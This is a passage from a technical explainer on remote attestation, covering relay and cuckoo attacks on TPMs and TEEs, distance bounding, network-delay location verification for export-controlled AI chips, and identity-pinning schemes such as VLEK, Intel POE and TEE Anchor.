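A signal crosses a metre of cable in about 5 nanoseconds, so nearly all of the relay's extra 80 µs came from the computers and their network adapters. Some data centres have faster equipment. According to Puddu, InfiniBand connections can have delays as low as 7 µs, while the delay of the prototype's own USB connection varied by 10 to 20 µs. The prototype therefore can't reliably detect a relay to another server in the same rack over InfiniBand. For this case, Puddu suggests a faster device connected directly to the computer's internal bus.

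Relays over the internet are much easier to detect, because even very good connections between data centres in the same region take a millisecond or more. Puddu considers these relays more dangerous, since they let an attacker move the victim's data to a machine the attacker physically controls.

The ProximiKey keeps checking response times after the connection opens, in case somebody moves it to another machine. It pauses the connection after one reply of 205 µs or more, and ends the connection after two within a short period. Puddu puts the probability of wrongly ending a connection at 0.016% over ten years, which seems far too low. That figure is the square of the probability of one late reply, which implies that about 1.3% of the genuine platform's replies are late. At the proposed 83 checks per second, two late replies in a row would then occur about once every 75 seconds.

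### An extracted key passes the test

Timing doesn't help if the attacker has extracted an attestation key from another processor. Malware on the target machine can use the key to imitate an enclave, and its answers arrive on time because they come from the target machine. The same applies to Parno's attacker, who can give the malware a key taken from a TPM.

ProximiTEE has a separate procedure that protects against fake enclaves by recognising a particular processor, without relying on reply times. The owner restarts the machine once from the ProximiKey, which loads a very small operating system without network functions. The owner then presses a button on the ProximiKey, which gives a secret to an enclave. The enclave encrypts the secret so that only the same processor can recover it, and the ProximiKey stores the result. From then on, the ProximiKey trusts only an enclave that can recover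 this secret, and that enclave checks the others on the machine. The BIOS has to be trustworthy during this first start.

### A TPM that can move

Chakraborty and colleagues considered distance bounding for simTPM because a TPM on a SIM card isn't fixed to any phone. An attacker could put the card into another device and feed it any measurements. The card would then sign a false quote or release secrets meant only for approved software.

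Here the TPM card is the verifier. It has to check that its measurements come from genuine startup code in the phone that holds it. One option is to send all commands through the phone's TEE, which has a key certified by the phone's maker. But the TEE starts late, so the TPM would not be available for the first steps of startup. With distance bounding, the TPM would send the first program a random number and time how long it takes to return a signature on it. The TPM wouldn't have to time the later programs, because each program measures the next.

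The researchers measured 30 replies, which took between 563 and 894 µs even though the operating system wasn't running yet and couldn't interrupt. They set the limit at 721 µs, which 83% of the replies met. If the card requires at least 14 of 30 replies to meet the limit, it accepts an honest phone more than 99.999% of the time.

The fastest replies leave 721 − 563 = 158 µs for a relay. The researchers calculated that a connection of about 5.9 megabits per second would give an attacker some chance of success and concluded that attacks were feasible.

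### Nearby isn't the same as inside

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, who use a fingerprint as the challenge instead, write that signing times still vary too much for distance bounding, which tolerates errors of only a few nanoseconds. They add that precise measurements would also require ultra-wideband radios with very accurate clocks, wired directly to the security chip, and that ordinary devices didn't have these.

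ProximiTEE avoids both problems by timing encryption instead of a signature and using a cable instead of a radio. But it doesn't achieve anything like the precision they have in mind. The time that each system leaves for a relay can be converted into a distance:

| System | Timed step | Time left for a relay | Distance light could cover there and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching the Cuckoo | TPM quote | About 4 µs per quote | 0.6 km |
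| ProximiTEE | Encrypted number | About 41 µs | 6 km |
| simTPM | Signature | 158 µs | 24 km |

These systems rely on the delays that ordinary network equipment adds, not on the speed of light. An attacker can buy better equipment.

Their most basic objection would apply even with perfect clocks. Distance bounding shows that a genuine chip is within a certain range, but it identifies the target machine only if no other genuine chip is in that range. An accomplice's phone in the same room would pass, and so would the next server in a rack. They also object that ProximiTEE depends on a trusted device remaining intact while attached to an untrusted machine. This criticism is fair if ProximiTEE is used in a hostile operator's building, though Puddu assumes an attacker without physical access to the target machine.

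### Which country is an AI chip in?

A limit of a few hundred kilometres is useless to Alice but could be enough for a customs official. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but regulators have no reliable way to locate a chip after it is sold. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written by Brass and Aarne in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes locating chips by measuring network delays.

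Servers in known places, called landmarks, would exchange messages with a chip and time the exchange. Brass and Aarne expect this to locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km. GPS is much more precise, but they say anyone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that GPS signals often can't get through data centre walls.

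A later outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, turns the proposal into a procedure:

1. The landmarks time messages to one another to learn how delay relates to distance on the networks around them.
2. The chip proves its identity with a certified key.
3. Several landmarks each time about 20 replies and keep the fastest, because congestion can only slow a message down.
4. Each landmark converts its fastest time into a maximum distance, and the system combines these distances into a probable region.
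5. The system repeats the measurements over hours or days before it flags a chip as suspicious.

The outline cites research in Europe that used 80 landmarks to locate machines to within 100 km. It recommends placing more landmarks near sensitive borders, such as the one between North and South Korea.

### Why a relay can't make a chip look closer

Suppose a company says that its chips are in Tokyo but has moved them to Shanghai, about 1,760 km away. Light would need about 12 milliseconds for the round trip, and a signal in optical fibre, which travels at roughly two thirds of that speed, would need about 18. If a landmark in Tokyo gets an answer after 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 km, so it can't be in Shanghai.

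The company could set up a proxy in Tokyo that forwards each challenge to Shanghai, but the answer still has to make the whole journey. For a landmark L, a proxy P and a chip X,

distance(L, P) + distance(P, X) ≥ distance(L, X)

A detour is never shorter than the direct route, so a proxy can add delay but can't remove any. Added delay enlarges the area where the chip could be, which still includes Shanghai. The company can therefore make the chip's location less certain, but it can't produce evidence that the chip is in Tokyo.

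This reasoning requires that the system use a delay only to set a maximum distance. If it also takes a slow reply as evidence that the chip is far away, the company can shift the estimated position by delaying its replies to some landmarks more than others. Regulators also have to treat a vague answer, or none at all, as a failed check.

The outline converts delay to distance using a curve fitted to ordinary internet traffic, not a strict physical limit, and about 5% of the measurements fall on the wrong side of the curve. Brass and Aarne warn that an adversary could use dark fibre, a private cable that avoids the usual congestion and detours. If regulators accepted any answer within 20 milliseconds as coming from the Tokyo area, an answer sent over a direct cable from Shanghai might pass.

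### A decoy or a stolen key in Tokyo

If the landmarks accept an answer from any genuine chip, the company can leave one chip in Tokyo as a decoy to answer for all the missing ones. In this larger-scale cuckoo attack, the answers arrive on time without having to travel faster than light.

Giving every chip its own key, and recording which key belongs to which chip, prevents this because the decoy can then answer only for itself. But if the company extracts the keys from its other chips, it can put them all on an ordinary computer in Tokyo, which will answer every challenge correctly and on time. The check shows where the key is, but the chip may be somewhere else. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising chips by physical differences in the hardware instead of stored keys. Its prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small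 tests. The fingerprint would also have to be part of the timed answer, or the decoy could forward a measurement from the chip in Shanghai.

The same problem can arise without a stolen key. The outline says that most AI chips can't run the protocol, so the server's main processor has to run it for them. If the AI chip signs only once, at the start, and the processor answers the timed messages, the landmarks locate the processor rather than the AI chip. The outline therefore says that the processor should pass on only messages that the AI chip has signed.

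### The Chip Security Act

By November 2026, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, a bill on chip location introduced in May 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that it was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible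 to develop". The fund also says that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips.

Brass and Aarne estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a different IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It adds that a demonstration on H100 chips used Google's existing cloud servers, so the real cost could be lower.

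The Chip Security Act might not lead to timing checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department chooses from about four options, including timing.

Inspectors could also visit the sites where the chips are supposed to be. They could discover that a computer holding stolen keys had been answering for chips that weren't there. But the inspections in the bill are only "periodic", and Rehman points out that owners could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive unless the visits are random or at very short notice.

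## Does knowing the platform's identity in advance solve the problem?

A relay works partly because the verifier accepts valid evidence from any genuine platform. With identity pinning, the verifier obtains a list of platforms before any attestation takes place and rejects evidence from every other platform, even if that evidence is valid.

The rule adds one condition to the usual four checks:

accept e only if V(e) ∧ id(e) ∈ L

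V(e) means evidence e passes the four checks, id(e) is the chip ID the maker has certified for the key that signed e, and L is the list.

Suppose the hospital has a list of the chip IDs of its cloud company's servers, and an attacker forwards the hospital's nonce to an Intel machine at home. The evidence comes back with an Intel certificate containing the home machine's chip ID, which isn't on the list. The attacker can't change the ID because Intel signed the certificate.

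### Forging evidence with a stolen key

Pinning also works against an attacker who has extracted the key from the home machine, as in TEE.fail. This attacker can forge any measurements and report data, but the signature is only valid with Intel's certificate for that key. That certificate contains the home machine's chip ID, so the attacker needs a key from a machine on the list to pass.

AMD's processors need more care because SEV-SNP evidence has a separate field for the chip ID, and someone with a stolen key could write a listed chip's ID there. According to an IETF page on AMD's key service, AMD's ordinary certificate covers the attestation key of one physical processor. The verifier therefore has to check that the certificate and the evidence refer to the same chip.

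Pinning fails if the attacker had the chip first. They could buy a server, extract its key and sell the server to the cloud company, which then adds the chip to its list. The attacker can then forge evidence for that chip from anywhere. *TEE Anchor* makes the organisation responsible for safe purchasing, and suggests resetting such a machine's attestation data before putting it into service.

### Relaying to another machine on the list

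Suppose the list contains a thousand servers, and malware has taken over the one the hospital is using. If the evidence contains only a nonce, the malware can forward the nonce to any of the other 999. In a public cloud, the attacker may not have to break into anything, because they can rent a confidential VM on a listed server and start the approved software there.

With a TPM, the hospital can solve the problem by naming the exact machine it expects. The malware then has to use the TPM in its own server, and that TPM has recorded the malware.

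With a TEE, knowing the machine's identity in advance isn't enough, because the evidence describes only the protected code. Malware outside the TEE can forward the challenge to a clean confidential VM on the same server. The chip ID will be correct even though the hospital's connection ends in the malware.

Session binding closes this gap. If the evidence is tied to the connection and the chip is on the list, the hospital knows that its connection ends in approved software on one of the listed machines. That's sufficient if the hospital doesn't mind which machine it is.

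The attestation still has to be soundly bound to the connection. In the attacks on attested TLS that need a leaked private key, the attacker forwards the nonce to the server the client meant to reach. That server is on the client's list of pinned identities, so pinning doesn't stop the attack.

### Registering a machine at installation

An organisation can build the list for servers with TPMs from their endorsement keys. When staff install a server, they read its TPM's endorsement certificate and store the public key next to the server's name. When the server later requests a certificate for a new attestation key, the organisation's certificate authority follows the usual exchange, but encrypts its challenge to the stored key and puts the server's name in the certificate. If malware forwards the challenge to a different TPM, that TPM can't decrypt it.

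Google has built a list of this kind for its Intel TDX servers, using chip IDs instead of endorsement keys. Before that, nothing in the evidence connected a processor to Google. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that anyone could download Google's published firmware, run it in a basement, and produce evidence that looked just like evidence from a Google data centre.

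Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a guide for customers, describes the new check:

1. The customer's tool verifies the evidence in the usual way, including the nonce.
2. It takes the chip ID from Intel's certificate and looks it up in a public registry. The record gives the zone where the server is and the time when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates.
3. It computes a hash of the customer's project number, zone and VM number, and compares the result with a field in the evidence called MR_OWNER, which Google fills in for each VM.

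The third step guards against an attacker who rents a VM on another listed server, because that VM has a different number. But Google's host software supplies the MR_OWNER value when it creates the VM, so this step is only as reliable as that software.

In the guide's demonstration, the tool runs inside the VM and gets the VM's number from a local Google service. A hospital that suspects the machine should take the number from its own account records instead.

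Flashbots, the research group behind BuilderNet, has already added the registry lookup, which takes a single web request, to its verification software. It would still prefer a scheme that any hosting company could adopt.

### Four schemes for confidential VMs

AMD, Intel, a Japanese company and an alliance of blockchain firms have each proposed a way to show whose machine is answering.

An SEV-SNP processor normally signs its evidence with a key unique to the chip and its firmware version. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes an alternative key that belongs to a cloud company.

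Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) leaves the evidence unchanged and adds a separate signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a particular owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format for the statement.

Acompany's *TEE Anchor* works much like POE but isn't limited to Intel. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry that links each chip ID to the building where the server runs, according to zkVerify (2025), an alliance member.

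| | VLEK | POE | TEE Anchor | Proof of Cloud Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is signed | The public half of a key that a cloud company's machines share | A machine's ID and its owner's name | A chip ID and the type of TEE | A chip ID and a location |
| Who signs | AMD | The owner, or another company on its behalf | The organisation that manages the machine | Several members of the Alliance |
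| How to revoke it | AMD's revocation list | Expiry, a machine reset, or revoking the signer's certificate | The organisation's revocation list | The Alliance's revocation list |
| Processors | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

### One key for a whole cloud company

AMD derives each VLEK from a secret seed that it keeps for each combination of cloud company and processor generation. The company requests the key for a particular machine, whose firmware then signs with it. The certificate contains the company's name, so a verifier needs no separate list. The 2023 definition covers the Milan and Genoa generations of server processor.

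The key depends on the company, the processor generation and the firmware version, but not on the chip, so the company's machines share it. An attacker who extracted it from one machine could pose as any other machine with the same firmware. Under the other three schemes, a stolen key identifies the chip it came from.

Revoking one company's key also looks difficult. AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates, but such lists identify certificates by serial number, and every VLEK certificate has the serial number zero. AMD could revoke the certificate above them in the chain, but that would affect every cloud company using that processor generation. A verifier could instead refuse the affected firmware version, since newer firmware gets a new key.

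VLEK is also meant for cloud companies. *TEE Anchor* finds it hard to read AMD's documentation as allowing other organisations to use it.

### Letting the owner sign

POE and TEE Anchor both let the owner vouch for the machine. The verifier checks the evidence, reads the machine's ID from it, and looks for that ID in a statement the owner has signed.

On Intel machines, TEE Anchor uses the PPID, described earlier, while POE uses a Platform Instance ID (PIID), which changes when the owner performs a factory reset. An old endorsement no longer matches the machine after a reset, which is useful because Bronk and colleagues define no way to revoke a single endorsement.

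An owner can also divide its machines into batches and sign each batch's endorsements with a different certificate. Revoking a certificate cancels all the endorsements in its batch, so the owner has to issue new ones for the machines it wants to keep.

A POE is only as trustworthy as its signer. An attacker could sign a correctly formatted POE that names a famous cloud company as the owner of a machine in a garage. Bronk and colleagues require the verifier to pass the owner's name on to the customer without evaluating it. They also recommend passing on the signer's name, so that the customer can notice if the two don't match.

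TEE Anchor puts the chip ID into the kind of certificate that websites use. It doesn't certify the machine's attestation key, because that key changes with every security update and the organisation would have to issue a new certificate each time. It also doesn't need a TPM, unlike Data Center Execution Assurance, where the TPM accounts for much of the delay.

Neither scheme covers the host's software. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach consider this acceptable when the cloud company owns the machine and runs the host. If an unknown third party runs the host, they recommend DCEA, which also measures the hypervisor.

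### What TEE Anchor costs

The prototype has been public since the paper appeared in September 2026. Each test ran at least 200 times:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra time to verify TDX evidence | About 5.2 ms, or 36% |
| Extra time to verify SGX evidence | About 5.5 ms, or 4.5% |
| Registering a machine | 5.7–7.1 ms |
| Checking the revocation list | Less than 1 ms more |

The percentages differ because the SGX test sent the evidence to a Microsoft service over the internet, which took much longer than checking it locally. The times don't include producing the evidence or downloading the organisation's certificates. The Arm test used an emulator because no suitable hardware was on sale.

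Five milliseconds is small next to the time that a connection needs anyway, so speed is no argument against pinning.

### Can TEE Anchor stop attacks on attested TLS?

*TEE Anchor* argues that pinning also limits diversion attacks and the relay attacks that exploit a leaked private key. The argument has four assumptions:

1. Any confidential VM that passes attestation is as trustworthy as any other.
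2. A TEE offers no protection against physical attacks.
3. Private keys leak from a TEE only through physical attacks.
4. The server refuses weak cryptography, and its measurements show this.

The first two imply that a diversion does harm only if it leads to a machine that an attacker can physically reach. Pinning excludes such machines as long as the organisation physically secures its own machines.

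For relay attacks, *TEE Anchor* considers only designs that put something like the server's certificate into the evidence. In these designs, the attacker needs a private key from the server. Under the third assumption, they can get that key only by tampering with the server's hardware, and the organisation's guards prevent that.

The reasoning is valid, but the third assumption is doubtful, because a bug like Heartbleed or a faulty random number generator can also reveal a key. The attacker could then relay the challenge to the organisation's own server and receive evidence with a listed chip ID.

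The first assumption is also too strong for a hospital that must keep its records in one country, because TEE Anchor's certificate contains no location.

Binding the evidence to the connection's secrets is therefore the better defence against a leaked key. Pinning adds protection against forged evidence and against machines that an attacker can take apart, which no kind of session binding provides.

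### Who checks the first entry?

If Alice relies on a list, the person who writes it has to answer her question instead. Parno raised the same objection to having a third party certify which TPM is in which machine. He also objected that nobody had a clear way to tell the user which machine a certificate referred to. Even a correct certificate is little use to Alice if she can't match its description to the PC on the desk. This matters less to the hospital, which will never see its server and mainly wants to know who guards it.

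The cuckoo attack can return during TEE Anchor's registration step. An administrator takes the chip ID from the machine's Intel certificate, and the tool checks that Intel signed the certificate. The tool doesn't check any evidence from the machine at this stage, because the design assumes that the organisation's premises are secure. But if the new server already contained malware, the malware could supply the certificate of the attacker's machine. That certificate would be genuine, so the organisation would sign the attacker's chip ID.

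Requiring evidence with a fresh nonce wouldn't help, since the malware could relay the nonce too. The administrator could start the server from clean media before connecting it to a network, which removes both the malware and its route to another machine. This also works against malware that carries an extracted key, provided nobody has altered the server's hardware or firmware.

The Alliance relies on witnesses instead of a single administrator. At its first ceremony, during the 2025 Devconnect conference, members attested five machines hosted by OVH and Leaseweb. They sent random challenges, verified the TDX evidence as it arrived, and compared hashes of their results.

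Having several witnesses makes it harder for one dishonest witness to add a false entry, but it doesn't by itself defeat a relay, because the witnesses all judge the same answers. zkVerify mentions no timing check and no isolation of the machines from the network. Someone standing next to a server still can't see which processor signed the evidence on the screen.

The Alliance plans two stronger levels of checking, one that uses DCEA and one that monitors machines continuously. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, only the first level, with human witnesses, was operating in 2026, and visiting machines one by one wouldn't work for large numbers of them.

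### How does the verifier get an authentic list?

Even a correct list of chip IDs has to reach the verifier without an attacker changing it. If the hospital downloads the list through the server it is checking, malware on that server can add the attacker's chip.

Signed statements make this easier because the hospital needs an authentic copy of just the signing organisation's public key instead of every chip ID. The statements can then arrive by any route, even through the suspected server.

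The hospital still has to get that one key. Bronk and colleagues leave this to each customer and define no authority that vouches for the signers. *TEE Anchor* also does not specify how certificates are distributed. A large customer might receive the key with its contract, but a first-time customer of a small hosting company would probably get it from the company's website. The security of the list would then depend on the website's ordinary TLS certificate.

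Google's registry works this way. The record in its guide is a short text file with no signature, so the customer relies on the connection to Google's storage service. That is reasonable when the customer already trusts Google to guard the servers.

Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance trust each other less, so adding a machine to the list takes a majority vote. However, verifiers have to get both the list and the revocations from one database, which the Alliance governs and maintains.

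### When a machine is sold or moved

A chip keeps its ID when it leaves the building. If a cloud company sells an old server and forgets to update its list of known chip IDs, the buyer can extract the chip's key and forge evidence that still matches the list.

How long a server can still pass after it leaves depends on the scheme. Intel's POE tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. If a server leaves after one year and the owner does nothing, it can pass for up to four more, as long as the signer's certificates remain valid. Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods and suggest renewing endorsements whenever Intel's security updates require new certificates.

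An honest seller can reset an Intel machine, which gives it a new PIID, but a thief or a dishonest operator who removes a server won't do this.

With TEE Anchor, the organisation can revoke a server's certificate as soon as it notices the server is missing, without waiting for Intel or AMD. But checking the revocation list is optional, and a verifier that skips the check will keep accepting the server.

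Phala, another Alliance member, says users of its cloud can detect relocated hardware and revoke it immediately. This is hard to reconcile with a registry based on visits, because a witness can confirm where a server was on the day of the visit but not whether someone moved it afterwards.

Google's records contain a date, so a customer could reject a server whose certificates Google hasn't provisioned recently. The guide doesn't set a limit.

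Even a server that stays in its expected location is safe only while the people guarding it do their job. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, and considers a hidden attack by someone with legal or administrative power over the cloud company more likely than a break-in. The list can't protect against such an attack, because the company under pressure signs it.

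### Networks that wanted to admit anyone

For some blockchain networks, the whole point of a TEE was that strangers could contribute machines without anybody's permission. A list takes this away.

After the memory-bus attacks of 2025, every affected network that published a response either already had some control over who could join, beyond checking for valid evidence, or added one. Secret Network, for example, lets machines on Microsoft's cloud join without individual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are. Other machines need individual approval, through a list or a vote by the members.

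POE could widen the choice of hosting companies, since a small one could sign for its machines just as a large one does. People would still need to decide which companies to trust.

### What a recognisable chip gives away

Pinning requires each chip, or at least each owner's group of chips, to be recognisable. TPM designers introduced separate attestation keys to avoid this.

For a rented server, the loss of privacy is mostly commercial. Bronk and colleagues warn that others can use a PIID to track a machine across attestations, and that anyone who receives a POE learns who owns the machine. Anyone who has a server's chip ID can look up its zone in Google's registry. Two services that show the same chip ID must be sharing a processor, which would interest an attacker who wants to spy on one from the other. Resetting an Intel machine changes its PIID, which limits the tracking, but its owner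 then needs a new endorsement.

On a laptop or phone, the chip ID identifies a person's device. If every website could require it, clearing cookies or changing accounts would no longer prevent sites from linking one visit to another.

Direct Anonymous Attestation deliberately hides which TPM signed a quote, so a verifier can't check the signer against a list of known TPMs or tell an attacker's TPM from Alice's.

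As a middle option, an organisation's certificate authority could check a TPM's endorsement key against the list and then issue a certificate stating only that the new attestation key belongs to one of the organisation's machines. The authority would know which machine it was, but the verifier wouldn't. VLEK certificates offer similar privacy because they name the cloud company but contain no chip ID.

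The drawback is that an attacker can substitute any machine in the group for any other. If a verifier can't tell 500 laptops apart, malware on one of them can present a quote from any of the other 499. Session binding can still give the verifier a private connection to one of the healthy laptops, without revealing which. But a user in Alice's position needs to know whether the laptop she is typing on is healthy, so her checking device has to recognise that laptop's TPM.
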